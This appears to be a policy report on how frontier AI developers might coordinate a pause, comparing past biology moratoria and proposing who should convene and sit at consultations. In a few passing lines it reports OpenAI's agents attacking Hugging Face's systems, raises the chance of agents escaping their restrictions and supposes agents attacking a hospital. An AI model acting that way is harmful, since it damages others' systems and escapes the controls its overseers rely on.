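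On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with strains that already spread between ferrets. It did not cover publication, and the journals printed both studies in full that May and June, while the pause was still on. Fouchier acknowledged that the researchers feared the government might stop their work, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). Michael Osterholm, the director of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, welcomed the pause but thought it overambitious to expect an international plan in 60 days. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both studies, said researchers were worried about an open-ended moratorium and would re-evaluate after the 60 days.

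The pause on avian flu transmission studies lasted a year. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) listed three aims for it, which were to allow time to explain the benefits of the work, to describe the safety measures, and to let organisations and governments review their policies. Researchers could achieve the first two by talking, and none of the three required anyone to find that the benefits outweighed the risks. The researchers who declared the aims met also wanted to resume the work.

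Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). He objected that nobody had carried out an independent risk-benefit assessment, and that handpicked panellists, some with conflicts of interest, had dominated the official meetings. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that an independent assessment was still missing, but said the pause had led to closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions. Both points seem fair, as the year-long pause left the debate better informed but didn't settle it.

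The exit was also uneven. The researchers said that some countries had met the aims and others were close. The United States, which funded much of the work, had not finished its rules, and Fouchier said the group did not wait for them because nobody knew how long they would take. He expected to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the American guidelines. Governments also disagreed about what level of containment was safe. As Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) reported in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Canada required the highest containment level for such viruses, whereas a Dutch commission considered an enhanced version of the level below it adequate.

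### Bird flu: the US funding pause

In 2014, U.S. government laboratories admitted that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. On 17 October, the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the airways. It asked scientists with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. An agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

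This time the pause had a formal exit and would end when the government adopted a new policy, after advice from the same board that had reviewed the ferret studies and a conference at the National Academies. The government allowed six months for the advice and three for the policy, so the pause was meant to last less than a year. But the board did not deliver its recommendations until May 2016, and the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause for NIH on 19 December 2017, 38 months after it began.

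NIH at first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, citing NIH's director, later put the number at 21 and said that ten had received exemptions. The pause did limited harm to the remaining scientists. In two cases NIH let the researchers spend the money on other work within the same grant, according to *Research Reviews* from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office.

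The scope of the pause caused more trouble than its cost. "Gain-of-function" can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, or only the small set of changes that could start a pandemic. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how this ambiguity affected a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the pause did not apply, but required the researchers to stop work and notify the agency if an engineered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. Epstein points out that they were using different definitions.

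Under the review system that replaced the pause, the health department reviewed only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein writes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or the policy misses most of the research it was meant to catch. The policy also never covered privately funded work, which the executive branch cannot restrict without authority from Congress.

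A convener drafting limits on AI "capabilities research" will face the same difficulty, because nobody knows exactly what an experiment will produce until it is done. The growth condition in the Wuhan grant suggests a partial remedy, in which an agreement can let borderline work begin but require it to stop if it reaches a specified measured result. This works only if researchers report the result honestly.

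### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that any children pass the change on to their descendants. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit on it in Washington. The organisers, led by David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until researchers had resolved the safety issues and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They set no date and named nobody to judge whether society agreed.

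The academies had no regulatory power. A press report in the Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) predicted that scientists in most or all countries would accept the academies' moral authority, as scientists had after 1975, and called the presence of the Chinese Academy of Sciences a notable coup. Three years later, during the second summit, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). China later imprisoned him, but too late to prevent the births. An academy can take part in a summit without controlling every researcher in its country.

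In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed in *Nature* that governments each commit to allowing no edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could choose to allow heritable editing if it first gave public notice and consulted others. The proposal addressed how long a pause should last and who should decide, which the 2015 summit had left open, but governments did not adopt it as a joint commitment. The third summit, in London in 2023, still considered heritable editing unacceptable for the time being.

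In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations issued a new call for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline. The call followed a conference in Washington with scientists, bioethicists, religious leaders, company executives, patients and policy experts, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). This was a much broader group than the one at Asilomar. The organisations also proposed means of enforcement: stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes.

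These organisations mostly represent people who treat patients' existing cells, which does not affect future generations. A moratorium on embryo editing would barely affect their work, and they said openly that premature embryo editing could damage their field's credibility. It is much easier to call for a pause in someone else's research, though their safety argument may still be right.

The exit terms have also become less clear. Six months later, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), from the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), restated the call on behalf of the same three bodies, including ISCT. Under the new terms, heritable editing should remain off limits until there is robust governance, a compelling medical reason and safety data across several generations, starting with monkeys and apes. These animals take years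 to mature, so collecting the data could easily take more than a decade. If the ten years end first, supporters and opponents will each be able to cite a text that favours them.

ISCT was responding to companies that claimed the technology was ready, and companies have not stopped making that claim. In September 2026, Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* reported on Origin Genomics, a New York company that aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

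Others object to how these consultations frame the subject. In *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), the organisers of a separate genome editing summit urged colleagues to set aside a "science-and-technology first approach" and discuss a wider range of questions, including who benefits from innovation and who bears its risks. Their objection resembles the complaint about Asilomar, which was held fifty years earlier. The ten-year call does not fully answer it, since a diverse group can still spend its time on whether a technique is safe enough.

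### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror organism would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape immune defences, which have evolved to recognise the normal forms, and spread widely among people, animals and plants. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody create such organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support the work.

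The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so they were asking people to give up a distant goal rather than interrupt experiments that were producing results. Further meetings in 2025 included one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and one in Manchester in September. Scope was again a central difficulty. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and may make useful drugs, but some parts researchers would like to build, such as a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, would also bring a whole mirror organism closer.

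In July 2026 the recommendation about funding became U.S. policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and lists the creation of mirror organisms as an example. The policy is a prohibition rather than a pause, though it generally allows purely computational work to continue. Institutions that receive no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although refusing could affect their eligibility for federal money later. The policy acknowledges that stopping everyone in the United States from doing this research would take legislation.

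Mirror life is the only one of the four cases in which scientists called for restraint long before anyone could do the dangerous work. The lack of a breach so far proves little, because nobody is yet able to do that work.

### How far the comparison carries to AI companies

The table compares the cases with frontier AI on four conditions that affect whether a pause holds. The entries are rough judgements.

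| Case | Who could do the work | Cost of stopping | Detecting a breach | Who controlled the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small but growing number of laboratories | Months of delay | Hard before publication | Mostly NIH |
| Bird flu | A few specialised laboratories | One to three years of delay for some projects | Grant applications helped, private work was harder to see | Largely NIH in the United States |
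| Heritable editing | Potentially many laboratories and clinics | Low for most scientists, high for a start-up | Very hard before a birth | No single funder |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Low so far | Untested | Governments in part |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies | Potentially billions of dollars | Hard, since a company can hide a training run | Investors, customers and the companies |

AI companies have an advantage in coordinating restraint because there are so few of them. A convener could fit the heads of every frontier developer around one table, which would be impossible with every clinic able to handle an embryo. The greatest difference is in who funds the work. When NIH funded most of the research in an area, it could hold researchers to a voluntary pause and then enforce the rules that replaced it. Investors in an AI company have the opposite interest, because they funded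 it to get ahead. The biological cases also became harder to manage once businesses were involved. Cambridge had to reopen its rules for manufacturers, American virus policy never covered private work, and the companies now pursuing embryo editing have continued despite repeated calls to stop. A start-up like Origin Genomics resembles an AI developer more closely than anyone else in these cases does.

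Most of the biologists also lost little by stopping, since they kept their jobs and some could spend the same grant on other work. An AI company could do something similar by moving computing power from research to serving customers, as Larsen and Dean propose. That would protect its revenue, but not the part of its share price that depends on reaching more powerful models before its rivals.

Secrecy also matters more in AI than in biology. Biologists usually have to publish to get credit, so they would gain little by hiding a forbidden experiment for ever. Even He Jiankui announced what he had done. But an AI company can profit from a secret model by using it to write code or speed up its research. Reputation and scrutiny by colleagues, which may have been enough in 1974, would therefore not be enough to enforce restraint in AI.

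The Asilomar solution of matching precautions to risk is attractive for AI because it lets most work continue and reserves the strictest limits for the most dangerous models. But it relied on a safety measure that scientists could test by counting how many weakened bacteria survived. No developer can offer a comparable figure for the chance that an AI agent will escape its restrictions, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed that existing restrictions can fail. Until developers can measure that risk, graded rules would need wide safety margins, which would make them more burdensome.

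A company's board would also notice that these pauses ran far longer than planned. The 60-day pause lasted six times as long as announced, and the one-year funding pause lasted more than three times as long. Scientists accepted this, but a board that expects a 12-week pause to last nine months may refuse to start. An automatic end date would reassure the board, provided that no single participant can block the restart or extend the limit. Developers would also need to restart together. Fouchier was free to resume part of his work while Kawaoka waited for his government, and a similar gap between two AI companies could decide which one leads.

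Finally, someone without a stake in the work should help decide when it resumes. The flu researchers decided for themselves when to end their pause, and critics were still demanding an independent assessment on the day it ended. The Cambridge residents, who had no laboratory to reopen, needed about five months and 100 hours of hearings and discussion to reach a decision that the whole city council, including a mayor who had fought the research, was willing to vote for.

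## Choosing who convenes and who takes part

Cambridge's city council could refer the DNA question to a board of residents because the council had the power to act on their answer. Anthropic has no such power over its rivals, and it could gain or lose a lot of money from any agreement they reach. It could still convene the talks itself, or leave that to an industry body, an independent institute or a government. The ratings below are rough judgements.

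| Convener | Access to information | Trust | Speed | Power to act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Complete for its own models, poor for its rivals' | Low among rivals and critics | Can start within weeks | Can change only its own conduct |
| Industry body | Good where members agree to share | Low among critics and companies outside it | Weeks if the body exists, months if not | Can set conditions of membership if members vote for them |
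| Independent institute | Whatever the companies choose to provide | Potentially high on all sides | Months, including fundraising | None |
| Government | Can compel disclosure where it has legal authority | Varies with the government | Months to years | Can make binding rules |

### Developers and their industry bodies

A developer can invite participants without anyone's permission, and it knows things that outsiders do not. When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, it said the institute had information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and would report candidly on it. It also promised that the institute would engage with workers and industries facing displacement. But Anthropic knows only its own models well, and a rival would be reluctant to share its training schedule with Anthropic.

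The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already has a way for companies to share some of this information. In March 2025 its members agreed to share what they learn about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum is funded by members' fees and does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*. Its operating revenue in 2025 was $3 million, far less than a pause could cost any of its members.

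In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives. The annual report lists no such board, but it does list six directors, who work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither Elon Musk's AI company nor anyone from civil society has a seat. These six companies would have to agree to Alaga and Schuett's idea of making pausing a condition of membership. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026).

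Three of the Forum's founders are now planning a separate body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

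The companies' model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. The planned AI body would have no government oversight, and its founders have not said what enforcement powers it would have. Stan notes that the founders first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A body that starts without Meta could still write useful tests, but it would be a poor place to negotiate a limit that Meta has to observe.

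### Institutes and governments

An independent institute, such as a university centre or a professional mediation organisation, has no model to sell. Rivals might each give it figures in confidence that they would never give one another. However, it can't compel them to, and it depends on donors. The Meridian Institute managed the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme funded jointly by AI companies and philanthropists. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. This put the companies' own association in charge of money intended partly for independent evaluation of their models. An institute that convenes talks on a slowdown should name its successor in advance, and the successor should not be an industry body.

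Governments have resources that no institute can match. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, lists classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in weapons. But she notes that the US government lacks access to the models, the latest evaluation methods and the developers' staff. It could acquire these. Because there are only about five frontier developers to assess, she thinks setting up a government-run system could be faster than building a private auditing industry from nothing, and the result more independent.

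The main problem is finding a willing government with authority over the companies. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", The Straits Times reported. By contrast, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called on 22 September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. These leaders could convene talks quickly, but most of them would have little direct control over an American company's training runs.

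The best arrangement is probably to split the job. An institute would run the meetings, developers would supply the evidence, and at least one government would promise in advance to answer the recommendations by a fixed date. If no government will do that, the institute can still go ahead, but it should tell participants that only the companies will decide what to do with the recommendations.

### The case against talks led by Anthropic

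Whoever convenes a consultation chooses the question, the guests and usually the person who writes the summary. If Anthropic were the convener, it would make those choices while leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that held every developer in its current position would keep Anthropic in front. Even talks that produced no limit could help the company, because it could tell investors and regulators that it had tried to reach one.

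In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. In his longer article, Karpf complains that Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing it already does, so its rivals would bear most of the new cost. He also expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, which is hard to dismiss because Anthropic has loosened its safety policy.

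Karpf thinks inviting outside evaluators would not solve the problem. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator who sits among its staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money has to come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal. He argues that bank supervisors have more influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

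David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, accuses the companies of regulatory capture, meaning they want to shape the rules to serve themselves. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him describing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Axios reported that in December 2026 he made the same charge against Amodei's November proposals. His most specific complaint concerns a draft safety bill that he says Anthropic wrote. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so start-ups would eventually cross that line while still far behind the leaders. Sacks says the bill would in time cover most of Silicon Valley.

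Smaller companies have the same worry. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams needed for a complex certification process, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed, but start-ups do not. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but says the dispute is over who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times.

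Karpf and Sacks want opposite remedies. Karpf wants a government that can punish companies. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the developers to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, to government approval of models. No proposal could satisfy both, but a convener can address the complaint they share by giving up control of the process.

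### How far the replies go

Amodei answered in August 2026 that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Some evidence supports this. In June Anthropic proposed a testing regime, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, gave the evaluator no power to block anything. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to offer the government a veto over its own products, although the company with the largest compliance team might expect to cope best with that veto.

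The threat to start-ups is also fixable. Sacks himself wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Legislators could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or define it by what a model can do. Anthropic argues that slowing down without conditions would let a rival take the lead. Liability has a different weakness, because a court can award damages only after the harm, when it may be too late to matter.

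These replies defend Anthropic's proposals fairly well, but they don't explain why Anthropic should choose the participants. The company can contribute everything it knows as a witness. It would probably learn more about its rivals' intentions at a meeting convened by someone else, since a rival that suspects a trap will stay away.

### Keeping the convener independent

Hassabis expects most of the money for a standards body to come from industry, because testing needs expensive computing and talented staff. A consultation is much cheaper, but companies may still have to pay for it. To keep it independent, they can put the whole budget into a fund before the first meeting, with no single company contributing more than, say, a fifth. A trustee with no ties to AI companies would release the money on a fixed schedule, so a developer that left because it disliked the draft couldn't withdraw its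 contribution.

The chair should come from outside the industry, hold no shares in any developer and agree not to work for one in the two years afterwards. The last condition addresses the revolving door that Karpf describes. Participants who don't work for a developer could choose the chair from a public shortlist, so that the companies can't pick a friendly one.

The convener should also publish its invitations, including who nominated each person, who pays them and who declined. If every union refuses, readers of the final text should know that. Khan similarly argues that a regulator that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable participant, and that open public consultation helps to prevent capture. Publishing the invitations makes a one-sided guest list much easier to spot, although it does not stop a company from lobbying participants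 in private.

### The facial recognition walkout

An independent convener can still fail if the companies have no reason to give anything up. In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, announced multi-stakeholder talks between companies, government and civil society on a voluntary code of conduct for the commercial use of facial recognition.

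Privacy groups wanted companies to get people's permission before identifying them. They eventually asked about an extreme case, in which a company that someone has never heard of identifies them by name and tracks them as they walk down a public street. The industry participants would not agree to require permission even then. Illinois, Texas and Europe already required it for commercial systems, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

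In June 2015, after 16 months and 11 meetings, nine privacy and consumer advocates walked out together. In a joint statement published by EFF (2015), they said that people deserved more protection than they were likely to get from the talks. In her own statement on the decision to withdraw, Grant (2015) called the process "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business. That seems right, since if the talks collapsed, the companies could carry on as before wherever the law allowed it.

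The talks continued, and NetChoice, an e-commerce trade association, said the groups' absence "won't stop us" (Consumer Watchdog, 2015). Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of the nine, had already said that without consumer groups it would be an "industry" stakeholder process (CIO, *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*). On 15 June 2016, a group of the participants reached consensus on best practices (NTIA, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*). The Consumer Federation of America complained in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that the text merely "encouraged" companies to "consider" matters such as whether people had enrolled voluntarily.

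Industry defended the results. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) says the technology had too many different uses for detailed rules to be practical. The Interactive Advertising Bureau said 28 months of discussion had left it better informed about what consumers expected, according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*. That may well be true, but the talks were meant to protect people's privacy.

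A convener of AI talks could avoid some of this. It should raise an extreme case at the first meeting, such as whether a developer should stop using a model whose agents have just attacked a hospital. If some developers won't accept a limit even then, the critics will find out in the first week instead of the sixteenth month. A government could also say what it will do if the talks fail, so that refusing to agree has consequences. And the convener should invite companies themselves instead of their trade associations. Bedoya said that most leading companies already left facial recognition off until customers turned it on, while their associations argued for weaker protection.

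### When critics have seats but little influence

Large technology companies formed the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, in 2016 to bring businesses and civil society together. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, and over half were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned in 2020 after about a year as a member. Its resignation letter said that it had learned from its peers, but that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now also said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

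Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but the Partnership took no position on a ban. Its members included both campaigners for bans and leading vendors, so a consensus was unlikely. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, answered that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reports that she cited some incremental changes but declined to name the companies involved in part of the work. Outsiders therefore could not check her claim. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper.

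A majority of seats does not guarantee influence if the companies can ignore the outcome. Every developer should therefore have to say publicly whether it accepts each recommendation, and why. The convener should also let participants publish dissents, so that a group that wants a ban has less reason to leave just because others disagree.

The same weakness appears in a much larger body of evidence. MSI Integrity, a research organisation, spent a decade examining 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives that set human rights standards for companies, according to *Rethinking MSIs* from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic. These initiatives did more than hold meetings. Their governing bodies included several kinds of stakeholder, and they checked members' compliance through mechanisms such as monitoring or complaints procedures, according to MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). MSI Integrity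 nevertheless concluded that "this grand experiment has failed", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*. The initiatives did not hold companies to account, protect people from abuses or give victims access to a remedy.

MSI Integrity did think that such initiatives could be important places for learning, dialogue and building trust. Its verdict is therefore a good argument against leaving the same forum to enforce a pause, but not against a consultation that only gathers views or drafts proposals. The human rights initiatives also dealt with harms that were already happening to identifiable people, whereas the victims of an AI accident may not know in advance that they need a representative.

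### Asking the public

Companies have sometimes consulted people who belong to no organised group. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how AI models should behave. OpenAI compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The two organisations trained an experimental model on the results, and Anthropic later adopted one of the public's principles, on disability rights, for Claude.

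Public input changed something in both cases, which Access Now could not say of its year in the Partnership. But the changes demanded little of the company, which asked participants how a chatbot should behave and kept the final say over which of their answers to use. It did not ask either group whether it should build a more powerful model at all. A survey also gives people little time to learn about a technical subject, whereas the Cambridge residents spent 100 hours on theirs.

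Organisers can choose members of the public by lot. They write to several thousand randomly chosen households, then draw names from those who reply so that the group roughly matches the population in age, education and region. The disadvantage is that the group is small. If one person in five holds a particular view, the chance that nobody in a random group of ten holds it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Organisers can reduce this problem by running a survey alongside the meetings and giving the group the results.

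### Who needs a seat

**Rival developers** at the talks must include those that oppose a slowdown, because one holdout can keep all the others racing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should therefore include Meta, even though their meeting would be more harmonious without it. Rivals will also need legal advice on what they may discuss, however the dispute over an antitrust exemption is resolved. Open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to download, need their own seats. They can't recall a model after publishing it, so a rule that relies on withdrawing models after release would not work for them. Some of these seats could go to Chinese developers.

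**Officials** can explain what a government would be willing to enforce. They should come from several countries and include people who regulate competition and labour as well as those who work on AI.

**Evaluators** such as METR know the most about models built by others, but their access depends on the developers. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The convener should therefore balance evaluators with researchers who take no money from developers, and should not count either group as representatives of the public.

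The convener should invite **critics who want a halt**, even though they are the people a developer is most tempted to leave out. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported. The convener should not ask them to drop the suit. Company lawyers will worry that anything said in the room could become evidence, so the companies may prefer to answer these participants in writing. That is inconvenient, but a consultation that excluded opponents for going to court would have trouble claiming to represent civil society.

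**Unions and affected industries** often have different priorities from safety campaigners. A union may care more about how quickly employers introduce AI than about how quickly developers train it. A bank that has rebuilt its customer service around one model may fear losing updates to that model. Hugging Face also belongs in this group because OpenAI's agents attacked its systems.

### A plan for 60 seats

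The plan below assumes that the consultation has a mandate to advise and that there are five frontier developers. No precedent dictates these numbers.

| Group | Seats | Share | Paid places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, two people each | 10 | 17% | 0 |
| Open-weight and smaller developers | 8 | 13% | 2 |
| Officials | 8 | 13% | 0 |
| Evaluators and independent researchers | 8 | 13% | 4 |
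| Advocacy groups, at least four of which want a halt | 8 | 13% | 8 |
| Unions | 4 | 7% | 4 |
| Affected industries | 4 | 7% | 0 |
| Members of the public, chosen by lot | 10 | 17% | 10 |
| **Total** | **60** | **100%** | **28** |

Developers hold 18 seats, or 30%, which is enough for each to speak for itself but too few to outnumber everyone else. Advocates, unions, researchers and the public hold 30 seats between them. Each frontier developer sends one person who knows its research plans and one who works on safety, since the two may disagree. For the other groups, the convener picks organisations from public nominations, and each organisation chooses its own representative.

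Paying participants matters because a company can send staff to every meeting on full salary, while a small charity may have to stop other work to attend. If the consultation takes six days of meetings and six of preparation, paying 28 people $400 a day would cost $134,400. Travel and accommodation at $3,000 each would add $84,000, bringing the total to $218,400. That is about 7% of the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025, so cost is a weak reason to invite only people whose employers will pay.

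Some participants will leave, and the convener should publish a rule for replacing them before the first meeting:

1. Every group except the frontier developers names reserves in advance. Five reserves for the public members attend all the sessions, so that they can step in without having to catch up.
2. A reserve from the same group takes an empty seat within 14 days. No other group can claim it.
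3. If a frontier developer withdraws, its seats stay empty, so its rivals cannot gain from its departure.
4. Anyone who leaves may write a statement of up to two pages, which the convener publishes with the final text.
5. If any group has fewer than half its members for more than 21 days, drafting stops while the convener tries to fill the seats. After another 30 days the others may continue, but they must name the missing group on the first page of whatever they publish.

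Suppose five of the eight advocates walk out because the companies refuse to discuss a halt. If four reserves agree to serve, the group has seven members and work continues. If the reserves also refuse, only three members remain and drafting stops. A group could abuse the rule by leaving just before a text it dislikes is ready, but that would delay the others by at most 51 days. During that time the companies could try to persuade the group to return, which NetChoice and its allies had little reason to do in 2015.

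## Including China and other countries

A consultation with every American developer would still leave out foreign companies that could keep working while the Americans stopped. Westover estimated in November that the United States led China by several months. The lead in computing is larger. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China is probably many years behind in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier with much less computing power at home, although some also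 rent it abroad.

### What happens if only American companies stop

Suppose the American lead is six months and American developers pause for three. If Chinese developers continue at their usual pace, the lead shrinks to three months. But they also learn from American models and papers, so they would probably slow down too. If a fraction f of their progress depends on American advances, a pause of d months leaves a lead of 6 − (1 − f)d months. With f at one half, a three-month pause leaves a lead of 4.5 months, and a year-long pause eliminates it. Nobody knows the real value of f, but a short pause is much easier to defend than a long one because it gives up less of the lead.

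Several leading Chinese developers make the problem worse by publishing their models' weights. Once they reach the level at which American developers paused, anyone could download an equally dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected in May that Chinese models would soon match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, and pointed out that a model can cause catastrophic harm no matter where its developer is based.

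But open models also help defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them to respond. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Delangue is not neutral, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but a ban on releasing them would have taken away the tool his team used.

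Open weights also make the gap easier to measure, because an evaluator can download a Chinese model and test it without anyone's permission. The results don't cover models that a company keeps private.

### Should democracies agree first?

Amodei's three steps leave authoritarian governments until last. In June 2026 he proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. The coalition could start without waiting for China. Its members already control most of the computing power, and their courts, journalists and whistleblowers make cheating harder to hide. Denying China chips would also lengthen the lead they need to slow down safely. Some American officials also consider losing the race to China worse than any risk from racing. Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won,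 as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

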